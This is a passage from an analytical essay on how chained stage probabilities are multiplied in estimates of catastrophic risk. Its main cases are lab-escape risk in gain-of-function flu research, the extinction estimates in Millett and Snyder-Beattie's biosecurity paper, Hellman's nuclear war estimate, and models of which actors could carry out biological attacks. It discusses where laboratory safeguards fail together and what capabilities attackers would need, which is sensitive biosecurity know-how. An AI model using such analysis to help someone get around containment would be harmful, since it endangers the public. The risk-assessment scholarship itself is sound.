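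They say less against the factor of 2. They accept that some engineered strains may be harmless to people, and suggest multiplying the risk by 25 percent if only a quarter are dangerous. But they point out that Fouchier had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They also argue that if results in ferrets are weak evidence about people, the experiments lose much of their value for predicting pandemics.

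### When nobody notices the infection

Three of Fouchier's safeguards work only if somebody notices the exposure. The worker then gets antiviral drugs, gives off less virus because of them, and goes into quarantine. These three reductions multiply to a factor of 50,000. If nobody notices, the worker gets no drugs and goes home as usual.

Fouchier says electronic monitoring and visual inspection make an unnoticed exposure unlikely. His product is right to within a factor of two only if fewer than 1 in 50,000 exposures go unnoticed. The next table shows what happens at higher rates.

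| Cases that the safeguards miss | Combined reduction |
|---|---|
| None, as Fouchier assumes | 50,000 |
| 5%, independently for each safeguard | About 1,200 |
| The same 5% for all three | 20 |
| The same 40% for all three | 2.5 |

In the third row, the 5 percent of exposures that go unnoticed account for almost all the risk, so more effective drugs or quarantine would hardly change the result. The drugs prevent four out of five infections after a noticed exposure and none after an unnoticed one, so unnoticed exposures cause 21 percent of infections. Any estimate of how well quarantine works has to be conditional on that share.

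(The figure of 20 is a little harsh, because vaccination can reduce the virus a worker gives off whether or not anyone notices. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess for that effect, it rises to about 34.)

These figures make it possible to divide up the whole gap of 40 million:

- The different reading of the infection records contributes 14.
- Containment and vaccination contribute 29, and the virus being less suited to people another 2.
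- The three safeguards that depend on detection contribute 20 even when all of them miss the same 5 percent of cases.
- Assuming that they would miss different cases contributes about 60.
- Assuming that they never miss any contributes about 40.

If the rest of Fouchier's chain is unchanged, a 5 percent chance of shared failure multiplies the risk by 2,500, to between 1 in 160 million and 1 in 13 million per laboratory-year. That is still about 16,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, so shared failure explains a large part of the disagreement but not all of it.

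The 5 percent comes from the simulation by Merler and colleagues, who found that 5 to 15 percent of escapes could go entirely undetected, depending on transmissibility and the chance of detecting each case. Using 5 percent is probably generous to Fouchier. To get that figure, they assumed that the authorities would identify each early case with a probability of 60 percent, and they counted an escape as undetected only if the authorities missed every case among the workers and their households. The first worker's own infection would go unnoticed 40 percent of the time, as in the last row of the table. However, the simulation relied on people falling ill and reporting it, and Fouchier's equipment alarms might reveal an exposure sooner.

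For viruses with low transmissibility, the simulated authorities contained nearly every escape they detected in time, and most outbreaks came from escapes they missed. The simulation already included quarantine, so dividing its results by 100 to account for quarantine would count it twice.

Incident records suggest that unnoticed infections are common, though a rate can't be calculated from them. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a 2008 review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, which suggests that the original failure often went unnoticed. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Williams, Lewis and colleagues describe a 2022 case in the Netherlands in which routine wastewater testing detected poliovirus and investigators traced it to a laboratory worker who had no symptoms. Vaccination could make unnoticed infections more likely if it prevents illness but not infection, and this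 would weaken the other safeguards.

Detection sometimes works. After a laboratory infection with SARS in Singapore in 2003, health officials traced 84 contacts, put 25 into home quarantine and found no further infections. But a year later, an outbreak that began with SARS researchers caused the last nine known cases of the disease. We can't tell from such episodes how often detection fails, because unnoticed infections are never recorded. Williams and colleagues say the real number of incidents is far higher than the known number.

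Safeguards can also fail together when the virus leaves the building. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of a BSL3 laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The people who received it had no reason to use special cabinets, take drugs or go into quarantine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) criticises Fouchier's defence for dealing mostly with mechanical systems when human error causes a high share of reported incidents.

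### How far the two sides moved

Fouchier accepted three of the criticisms in his April 2015 *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*: the factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed analysis, some of the viruses had no readily available vaccine, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus from the laboratory. He did not publish a revised figure.

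He rejected the CDC incidents as evidence because they had infected nobody. That seems wrong because the incidents, like Concorde's burst tyres, were near misses, and they occurred on a route where almost none of his reduction factors apply. If just one in 1,000 of the infections implied by his starting rate happened in another laboratory after a mix-up, and only his factor of 2 for the virus were kept, that route alone would carry about 1,400 times his total risk.

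In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) calculated the chance of at least one infection across a whole field of research. For 30 laboratories working for ten years, the chance is 45 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year and 0.03 percent at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Fouchier replied that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, which would reduce the total risk but not the risk at each laboratory. He also cited a decade of such studies without a recorded infection. Even at 0.2 percent a year, six laboratories would have had an 89 percent chance of that clean record, so the record barely helps to choose between the two rates.

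Klotz then accepted Fouchier's infection rate but gave each infection a 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 140 million people. The result is 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which Klotz considers unacceptable for any research project. With Fouchier's highest figure for onward transmission, the same calculation gives 0.004 expected deaths. So even a reader who accepts Fouchier's very low infection rate can call the risk negligible only by also accepting his factors for reduced shedding and quarantine, which depend most on somebody noticing the infection.

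Klotz's 10 percent is not well supported either. The letter cites Merler and colleagues for a 5 to 15 percent chance of a pandemic, but that range is their estimate of the chance that an escape goes undetected. A later assessment by Gryphon Scientific, which *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites, put the risk from accidents in all such US research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year, far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's.

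Rozell doubted that any such assessment could produce a consensus, partly because the two sides did not agree on what counted as evidence. That was probably true of the people involved, but much of the gap between the two calculations depends on a few quantities that laboratories could measure, such as how many hours people spend inside and how often regular blood tests of staff reveal unnoticed infections.

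## Passing one stage's range through fixed factors to reach extinction risk

To estimate the probability that a pandemic will cause human extinction, an analyst has to extend the chain past the last stage for which anyone has data. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did this in their 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which compares the good done by spending to prevent extinction from bioweapons with the good done by spending to prevent smaller attacks. One of their three separate estimates, Model 2, starts from accidents in the kind of research that Fouchier and his critics had argued about.

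| Step | Value | Running result, per year |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at a US laboratory causes a pandemic | 0.002 to 0.1% | 0.002 to 0.1% |
| Add deliberate misuse | Multiply by 2 | 0.004 to 0.2% |
| Add the rest of the world | Multiply by 4 | 0.016 to 0.8% |
| The pandemic leads to extinction | Multiply by 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million |

The top of the range is 50 times the bottom in every row. All of that width comes from the first row's range, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The other three values are fixed, so they add no width, although the authors call the last one "somewhat arbitrary".

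Suppose the extinction factor could be ten times higher or lower, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two lower bounds together and the two upper bounds together gives 1.6 in a billion to 8 in a million, a 5,000-fold range. If Gryphon's range and the extinction factor's range are both 90 percent intervals of independent lognormal distributions, sampling gives a 90 percent interval spanning a factor of about 420, more than eight times the published width.

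Allowing for uncertainty also raises the mean. If 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times the fixed value of 1 in 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make the general point that when a catastrophe seems extremely unlikely, being less sure of the estimate usually means the risk is higher.

### Gryphon's ratios and its guess

The US National Institutes of Health awarded Gryphon a $1.1 million contract for the assessment as part of the review that followed the 2014 funding pause, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study's leader described the method in a presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). A fault tree modeled the accidents that could infect someone, a branching process modeled whether an outbreak would escape local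 control, and a third model covered the worldwide consequences.

Gryphon sampled many inputs from wide distributions, which it built partly from interviews with laboratory staff. For centrifuge spills, *Supporting information event tree details and probabilities* uses 125 to 1,250 runs a year per laboratory. The concentration of virus in the tube varies a millionfold, with each power of ten equally likely.

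Human error mattered more than equipment failure, but Gryphon had far less information about how often people make mistakes. In its model, staff were about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Ritterson and Casagrande found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories and borrowed the other rates from different industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*, 2017).

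For this reason, Gryphon's main results are ratios. It estimated, for example, that work on pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 causes 0.10 times as many infections as work on seasonal flu at level 2, with a 90 percent interval of 0.07 to 0.15. The interval is narrow because the unknown error rates affect both kinds of laboratory, and correlated uncertainty narrows the interval for a ratio, although it widens the interval for a product. If staff everywhere drop tubes five times as often as Gryphon assumed, infections from dropped tubes rise fivefold in both kinds of laboratory and the ratio hardly changes.

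Ratios are enough to compare one experiment with another. In a later presentation with the same title, Casagrande considers an experiment that changes a recent seasonal flu strain so that existing immunity no longer recognises it. The new strain is two to three times as likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people, so the experiment multiplies the risk by 20 to 30. But he says the lack of data on human error "prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk".

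Model 2 requires an absolute risk. Gryphon offered one in a separate part of its report, which Klotz's *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) quotes at length. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, mostly working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. It then considered what would follow if three infections had gone unreported.

Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year. Gryphon estimated that about 2 percent of infections would cause a local outbreak and about 20 percent of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, so about 0.4 percent of infections would lead to a pandemic. That gives a 0.06 percent chance of a pandemic each year, or one about every 1,700 years. Gryphon's published range is one every 750 to 5,000 years, which is 0.02 to 0.13 percent a year. The number of infections is fixed at three, so this range covers only uncertainty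 about what happens after an infection.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not explain in their article how they turn these figures into a range of 0.002 to 0.1 percent. The high end could be the rounded figure for seasonal flu and the low end the figure for pandemic flu, since 0.02 percent multiplied by Gryphon's ratio of 0.10 is 0.002 percent. If that guess is right, much of the factor of 50 between the two ends is a difference between two kinds of laboratory work, not uncertainty about either.

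Klotz thinks three infections is probably too few, because workers may not notice an infection or may assume they caught it elsewhere. Three is the standard 95 percent upper limit when no infections are recorded in 2,000 laboratory-years, so it is cautious only if the record is complete.

Klotz also argues that the 2 percent stage is unnecessary because one infected worker can start a pandemic directly. Removing it would multiply the risk by 50, which equals the full width of the range carried into Model 2. Removing the stage goes too far, because a pandemic can't begin until the worker infects somebody else, and laboratories monitor and isolate their staff to prevent that. But the 0.4 percent may well be too low for the viruses in dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby used 5 to 60 percent for the same step, at least 12 times as much, with almost the same infection rate per laboratory. Part of the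 difference is that many people already have some immunity to seasonal flu.

### What the multipliers for misuse and the rest of the world assume

Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the accident risk because, by their account, Gryphon had concluded that misuse was about as serious as accidents. In the same journal issue, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, write that Gryphon found misuse to be at least as large a risk as accidents, which would make two the minimum multiplier. They add that malicious acts are harder to estimate than accidents because people's intentions and abilities are uncertain. Model 2 nevertheless uses a range for accidents and a fixed multiplier for misuse.

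In Gryphon's own comparison, Casagrande calculates that misuse would add as much risk as accidents if somebody covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, for example with a stolen vial or an infected animal. So few events would be enough because nobody monitors the public for laboratory infections. He argues that thefts have happened often enough for misuse to deserve as much attention as accidents. A reader who expects one such infection every 20 years should multiply the accident risk by 3.5 to 11 instead of 2. A reader who expects one every 1,000 years should multiply it by 1.05 to 1.2.

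The comparison covers only attacks on laboratories and thefts from them, and leaves out people who use published methods to make a virus themselves. Gryphon assessed that danger separately, without quantifying it, and found that flu research had little information risk left because scientists had already published the methods. Discounting published methods is sensible when deciding whether to fund the next experiment, since refusing the money wouldn't make those methods secret again. But an estimate of total extinction risk has to include the danger they pose.

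The multiplier of four is based on the assumptions that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States and that the rest is equally risky. If laboratories elsewhere were twice as risky, the multiplier would be seven. The amount of research elsewhere is also uncertain. Klotz quotes Gryphon as saying that a new discovery in virology may spread to as few as one or as many as 70 new groups worldwide within 10 to 15 years.

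### Can one extinction factor cover accidents and attacks?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure. They call it an excessively conservative guess, meaning a deliberately low one. They intend it to cover every route from a pandemic to extinction, including scientists who deliberately cause harm and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

A survey used elsewhere in the paper offers a rough check. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100, and *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports the median answers. For engineered pandemics, the medians were 10 percent for more than a billion deaths and 2 percent for extinction, which suggests that one in five pandemics of that size would end in extinction. The corresponding medians for natural pandemics were 5 percent and 0.05 percent, or one in 100.

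Most laboratory pandemics would kill fewer than a billion people. Gryphon expected 4 million to 80 million deaths from the escape of an unmodified flu virus. For a factor of 1 in 10,000 to agree with the survey's figures for engineered pandemics, only one laboratory pandemic in 2,000 would have to kill more than a billion people. With the survey's ratio for natural pandemics, the fraction would be one in 100. Neither fraction is absurd, but they differ by a factor of 20, so the survey gives little reason to treat 1 in 10,000 as exact.

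The same factor applies to accidents and misuse, which are equally frequent in Model 2. Casagrande's reason for treating them alike is that once a local outbreak has begun, how the first person was infected matters little. That reasoning holds for a thief who releases one stolen flu virus once, but not for attackers who choose or design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible and release it repeatedly in many places. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept this elsewhere in the paper. They assume that better health care would reduce extinction risk by only 1 percent, compared with 20 percent for smaller attacks, because an extinction-level pathogen would probably be one designed to defeat medical countermeasures.

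Suppose the extinction factor is 1 in 100,000 for accidents and 1 in 1,000 for deliberate releases. The average is then about 1 in 2,000, five times the published factor. Deliberate releases account for 99 percent of the extinction risk, but the range around the total still comes entirely from a calculation about accidents.

### Three kinds of range in one column

The paper's table of results lists the expected number of extinctions in a century under each model, which is in effect a probability.

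| | Printed range, per century | Lower figure | Upper figure | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.0005 to 0.02 | Survey median for natural pandemics | Survey median for engineered pandemics | 40 |
| Model 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | Low end of Gryphon's range, multiplied through | High end of Gryphon's range, multiplied through | 50 |
| Model 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | Biological warfare | Terrorism | 2.8 |

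Only Model 2's range expresses uncertainty about a single quantity. The two ends of Model 1's range come from different survey questions, one about engineered pandemics (2 percent) and one about natural pandemics. Since the paper is about bioweapons, only the 2 percent figure belongs in the estimate. A range for Model 1 would have to come from the spread of individual answers about engineered pandemics.

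Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. These roughly follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event less likely by the same factor. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, that factor is about three. The chance that an attack kills at least N people is N^−0.5, which for 5 billion deaths is about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that 5 billion deaths would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

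The calculation for war uses an exponent of 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. It assumes a new war every two years, a 10 percent chance that bioweapons caused the deaths, and a 10 percent chance of extinction afterwards. The resulting extinction risk is 5 in 10 million a year.

War and terrorism are separate dangers, so Model 3's total for a century is the sum of the two risks, about 0.00019, which is above the top of its printed range. A reader who mistook that range for an uncertainty interval would think Model 3 was the most precise of the three models, but it makes no allowance for uncertainty.

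Its inputs are far from certain. Changing either exponent by 0.1 changes that result about ninefold, because the calculation extends the curve across almost ten powers of ten. The rate of one attack a year is also doubtful. The formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person, but the rate comes from 42 bioterrorism incidents that Gryphon counted between 1972 and 2014. Many of these were hoaxes or threats, and only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. With one deadly attack in about 40 years, the terrorism figure would drop from 0.00014 to about 0.0000035 per century, well below the figure for war.

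### The models differ more than their ranges

Each model's printed range spans a factor of 50 or less, but the top of Model 1's range is 250 times the top of Model 2's, and the bottom is about 300 times the bottom of Model 2's. The highest figure in the column is 12,500 times the lowest. The ranges of Models 2 and 3 overlap slightly, and Model 1's overlaps with neither.

Part of the gap exists because the models cover different risks. Model 2 covers accidents and misuse in one field of research, and Model 3 covers war and terrorism at historical rates. These are mostly separate routes to extinction, so adding them makes more sense than treating them as estimates of the same risk. The sum is about 0.02 to 0.03 percent per century. The survey's 2 percent for engineered pandemics is still roughly 70 to 100 times higher.

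The survey respondents could take future technology into account, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their historical models miss what they regard as the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced bioweapons. They also warn that the survey was informal, did not correct for who chose to respond, and did not first train respondents to give accurate probabilities.

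Other writers disagree about which way the estimates err. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at one in 30, more than 400 times the top of Model 2's range, though his figure also covers disasters that permanently reduce humanity's potential without killing everyone. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts, argues that Ord gives too little support for his figure and that Millett and Snyder-Beattie provide little credible support even for their much lower ones.

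The overall risk estimate therefore depends more on how much a reader trusts each model than on where the truth lies within any one range. Someone who gives 90 percent credence to the historical models, at 0.02 percent per century, and 10 percent to the survey, at 2 percent, should put the risk at about 0.2 percent, ten times the historical models' figure.

### How much precision the conclusion needs

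Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their models as first guesses for comparing orders of magnitude, say the estimates could be off by many orders of magnitude, and say they deliberately chose low values. The 1 in 10,000 is low, at least in their view, but it is harder to accept that an attack rate that counts hoaxes is low.

Their conclusion can hold despite very large errors. They suppose that $250 billion would pay for a century of better health systems around the world and reduce extinction risk by 1 percent. They count extinction as a loss of about 10¹⁶ years of life, assuming that a population of 10 billion would otherwise last 1.6 million years. At the bottom of Model 2's range, the spending then costs about $1,600 per year of life saved. If they count only the benefit of preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands, the same spending costs at least $250,000 per year of life saved.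 Preventing extinction would still cost less per year of life saved if the extinction factor were 150 times too high, so a range around the 1 in 10,000 would have changed little in this comparison.

The margin depends on counting all those future lives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with benefits discounted by 5 percent a year, so that it counts mainly people alive now or soon. They compared the results with $100,000 per healthy year of life, which rich countries often consider a reasonable price for health care.

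| | Cost per year of life saved, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|
| Model 1 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Model 2 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Model 3 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

On Model 1, the spending is worthwhile by that standard even at the top of the cost range. On Models 2 and 3, it is too expensive even at the bottom, and the authors accept that ordinary health care would then be a better use of the money. They estimate that the spending becomes worthwhile at an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. The 2 percent survey figure works out to about twice that annual risk, while the highest annual figure in Model 2 is 125 times lower than the threshold.

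## Testing for dependence between stages

Even if every stage probability in a chain is reasonable by itself, the product can be badly wrong because of how the stages are linked. The links create three problems, and correcting one leaves the other two in place.

The simplest problem is a stage value that isn't conditional on the earlier stages. An analyst may have estimated it for an ordinary year, or from evidence about a different event. Hellman points out that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would create an international crisis and raise the risk of war between the United States and Russia or China. A crisis rate taken from ordinary years would be too low in a chain that began with such a war. The participants' recollections behind his own 2008 estimate may be about the wrong event, since they could have meant full-scale war rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon. Hellman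 adds in a footnote to his Stanford handout that they could also have meant a conventional war between the superpowers, which would make their odds too high for nuclear use. He says the two possibilities tend to balance, but gives no evidence for this.

The second problem, correlated uncertainty, can remain even when every value is conditional.

The third problem is that a stage probability is often an average over actors or situations that differ greatly, and those that get through the early stages are not typical of the rest. During the 1999 standoff at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an American general's order for fear of starting a war with Russia. Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed, because one of the two officers thought the risk worth taking. If half of all officers always obey such orders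 and half never do, a randomly chosen officer has a 50 percent chance of obeying three in a row, but multiplying the three 50 percent probabilities together gives 12.5 percent.

A mixed population also makes the stage values unconditional, even if no stage influences another. Each officer's answer to the third order may be unaffected by the first two, so an analyst who looks only for causal links between the stages can miss this effect.

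A few questions help to tell the problems apart:

- If you learned that all the earlier stages had happened, would you change this value? If so, it wasn't conditional.
- If you learned that another stage's probability was twice what you thought, would you change this one? If so, the uncertainties are correlated.
- Are the actors or situations that reach this stage like the ones that started? If not, the population is mixed.

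### What the published estimates allowed for

| Estimate | Conditional stage values | Correlated uncertainty | Mixed actors or situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | By definition, but one set of recollections may cover both late stages | Not modelled, though endpoint multiplication covers it | No, every crisis is like 1962 |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | No, all draws are independent | Partly, through the crisis and calm branches |
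| Carnegie workshops | Requested, but some participants struggled | No, participants gave no ranges | Partly, four scenarios per workshop |
| Samotsvety, London | Requested | No, pooled stage by stage | No |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Yes | Not modelled, though endpoint multiplication covers it | No, one infection rate for all laboratories |
| Fouchier | No, the safeguards never fail together | No, his own values have no ranges | No, every exposure is noticed |
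| Gryphon | Yes | Mostly cancels in its ratios | Partly, by virus and type of laboratory |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Model 2 | In form | Not applicable, only one stage has a range | No, one extinction factor for accidents and attacks |
| The same paper, Model 3 | In form | No ranges | Partly, war and terrorism separately |

Most of these analysts at least tried to use conditional values. They did much less about the other two problems.

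### Correlated uncertainty in Hellman's last two stages

Hellman's estimate has only two uncertain stages, so the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. We can hold the crisis rate at 2 percent a year and assume that the chance of nuclear use and the chance of escalation to full-scale war are each equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 percent.

| How the two uncertainties are related | Mean, per year | 90 percent interval, per year | Top divided by bottom |
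|---|---|---|---|
| One is high when the other is low | 0.15% | 0.11 to 0.18% | 1.7 |
| Independent | 0.18% | 0.05 to 0.38% | 7.5 |
| They rise and fall together | 0.21% | 0.03 to 0.46% | 16 |
| Endpoint multiplication | None | 0.02 to 0.5% (full range) | 25 |

The third row is the easiest to check. The two stages each have a 5th percentile of 12 percent and a 95th percentile of 48 percent. If they always move together, the 5th percentile of the product is 2 percent × 12 percent × 12 percent, or 0.029 percent. The same calculation with 48 percent gives a 95th percentile of 0.46 percent.

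If the stages are independent, all possible pairs of values can be represented as points in a square. The product of the two values is below 0.025 in 5 percent of the square's area and above 0.19 in another 5 percent. Multiplying those limits by 2 percent gives 0.05 and 0.38 percent.

The means follow from a standard formula, in which X and Y are the two stage probabilities:

mean of XY = (mean of X × mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

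The covariance measures how much the two stage probabilities vary together, and it is zero if they are independent. The mean of their product is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 0.18 percent a year after multiplying by the crisis rate. If the two probabilities are always equal, the covariance is the variance of one of them, (0.5 − 0.1)²/12 = 0.013. The mean product rises to 0.103, or 0.21 percent a year.

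Correlation between the stages doubles the relative width of the interval here but raises the mean by only 15 percent. It therefore has little effect on expected deaths, but it matters for estimating how likely the risk is to be very high. The chance that the annual risk exceeds 0.4 percent is about 3 percent if the stages are independent and 13 percent if they are correlated.

Correlation between stages also affects the mean in longer chains. If five stages each range from 10 to 50 percent, the mean is 2.7 times as high under full correlation as under independence. With ten such stages, it is 19 times as high.

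Positive correlation seems the natural assumption for nuclear escalation, since doubts about whether leaders can control a war apply to both stages. But the evidence can also imply a negative correlation. If Kennedy's odds of one in three to even were odds of full-scale war, they are an estimate of the product of the two stages' probabilities, not of either one. A higher chance that a first nuclear weapon is used then requires a lower chance of escalation to give the same product. An analyst who relied on those odds would be closer to the first row of the table than to the third.

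### When a few actors pass every stage

Suppose a catastrophe requires an actor to pass five stages. Of those who try, 99 percent are weak and pass each stage with probability 0.1, and 1 percent are strong and pass each with probability 0.9. For any one actor, the stages are independent.

The average pass rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. Multiplying it by itself five times gives about 0.000015, or roughly one success per 68,000 actors. The correct calculation multiplies along the chain for each kind of actor and then averages:

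0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01 × 0.9⁵ = 0.0059

That is about one success per 170 actors, roughly 400 times as many. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Among 100,000 actors, about 591 would succeed, and only one of those would be a weak actor.

| Stage | Pass rate among actors who reach it | Strong actors' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 8% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 45% |
| 3 | 46% | 88% |
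| 4 | 80% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 89% | 99.8% |

The middle column contains the true conditional probabilities, and their product is 0.0059. The probabilities rise from stage to stage because each stage removes most of the weak actors and few of the strong ones. About one actor in nine in the whole population can do what stage five requires. An expert who applied that figure to the actors who reach stage five would underestimate their probability of success by a factor of eight.

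Situations can be mixed in the same way. Hellman observes that a cooling pump has usually either failed or not, while crises vary continuously and it is often hard to tell which of two was more dangerous. Suppose that nine crises in ten are mild, with a 5 percent chance of passing each of his last two stages, and one in ten is severe, with a 75 percent chance of passing each. The average chance at each stage is 12 percent, and multiplying the two averages gives 1.4 percent. The correct chance that a crisis becomes a full-scale war is 5.9 percent, which comes from multiplying the stages separately for mild and severe crises and then averaging.

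The arithmetic is the same as for correlated uncertainty, since in both cases the average of the products differs from the product of the averages, but the practical implications are very different. If 1,000 actors from the mixed population try, about six succeed, and at least one success is almost certain. In a second case, all actors are alike, and we think there is a 99 percent chance that they are all weak and a 1 percent chance that they are all strong. Each actor's chance of success still averages 0.59 percent, but the chance that any of the 1,000 succeeds is only about 2 percent. If an analyst reports the average without saying where the variation comes from, readers can't distinguish these cases.

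### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled biological attacks to find out whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with great resources pose the larger risk. Each actor has to pass N stages between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing a stage rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

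If n(x) is the number of actors with power x and s(x) is their chance of passing one stage, the expected number of successes at that level of power is:

n(x) × s(x)ᴺ

As power rises, n(x) falls and s(x) rises. The number of stages decides which effect wins, because it is the exponent on s(x) alone.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each tenfold increase in power makes actors 100 times rarer. The pass rate at power x is x/(x + 100), which gives an S-shaped curve when power is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

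| Power | Actors | Pass rate per stage | Successes, 2 stages | Successes, 3 stages | Successes, 5 stages | Successes, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 98 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9% | 83 | 7.5 | 0.06 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 91% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With two stages, the million weakest actors cause more events than any other group. With five, they cause almost none, and with ten, the single most powerful actor is the most likely to cause an event. In the five-stage case, averaging the pass rate across all actors and then multiplying it over the stages would give a total about 26,000 times too low.

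Sandberg and Nelson report the same pattern from their model. If an event occurs, the expected perpetrator is very powerful, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of stages falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the most likely perpetrators. If the stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do.

That last result also holds with the invented numbers. If one stage of the five-stage chain is made a hundred times harder, so that its pass rate is x/(x + 10,000), total expected successes fall from 3.8 to about 0.12. A new technology that halved the difficulty of that stage would then nearly double the total, while one that halved the difficulty of any one other stage would raise it by about a fifth.

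Nelson has since argued, with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that work on AI and biology concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and under-examines threats from states and terrorist groups. The blogger almauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. The 2020 model supports their argument as long as an attack requires many stages, but it offers less support if technology removes some stages entirely.

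### Montague's objection

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that one stage is so much harder than the others that it determines who can succeed. To cause a global catastrophe, a designed organism would have to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it. How an organism spreads depends mostly on the environment and the behaviour of its hosts, so a designer cannot work it out from the organism's genes and would have to test it under realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive. Montague thinks that neither better biotechnology nor AI would remove this obstacle, because the designer lacks data about the outside world.

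Montague concludes that accidents and poorly resourced attackers cannot produce such an organism. States could, but generally avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to fight. That leaves organisations rich enough to pay for the testing, small enough to escape notice and malicious enough to want the result. His examples are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshpuram commune in Oregon, both of which carried out earlier attacks.

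Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model as finding that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson say nearly the opposite in their published abstract, so the two sides are closer than he suggests. They do disagree about the future. Sandberg and Nelson warn that weak actors will quickly become more dangerous as stages disappear, but Montague argues that the most important stage will not disappear.

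He says spread testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier stages, but gives no calculation for those figures. They also support his conclusion less than one might expect. In the invented five-stage chain with one stage a hundred times harder than the rest, the strongest actor accounts for about half the expected successes. If that stage is ten thousand times harder instead, total expected successes fall by a further factor of about 95. The strongest actor's share stays at about half, because raising the difficulty of a stage that is already very hard for everyone lowers everyone's chances by about the same factor.

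His argument about repeated testing is much stronger. A designer has to build, test and redesign many times, and each round needs new tests, so an actor in the chain has to pass the hard stage repeatedly. Requiring three passes through the stage that is a hundred times harder, instead of one, raises the strongest actor's share from half to about 99 percent. His case against weak actors therefore depends more on how often they would have to repeat the tests than on how hard one test is.

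Montague's point about states also reveals a limit of the 2020 model. In that model, power raises an actor's chance at every stage, but a powerful government may be less willing to attack than a small cult. If motive falls as power rises, a model that treats both as one quantity will overstate the danger from the most powerful actors. Montague's own conclusion covers only newly designed organisms. An attacker who used a known pathogen would skip the stage his conclusion depends on, although he argues that existing knowledge of the disease would help defenders contain it.

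### Four remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to write out everything that has already happened before each stage, and to make the estimate conditional on it. As an example of dependence, the National Academies note that reducing American vulnerabilities can change what an adversary does. A new defence may therefore alter an early stage of the chain as well as the late one it was built for.

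Evidence becomes scarcer with every added condition. Of 1,000 actors in the two-type example, only about eight reach stage four, so data on the true pass rate at that stage, 80 percent, would be very hard to find, and only expert judgment could supply the estimate. Data on the general population would be plentiful but would suggest a rate of 10.8 percent.

An analyst who knows what links the stages can split the chain by that shared cause, calculate a separate product for each case, and average the products according to how likely each case is:

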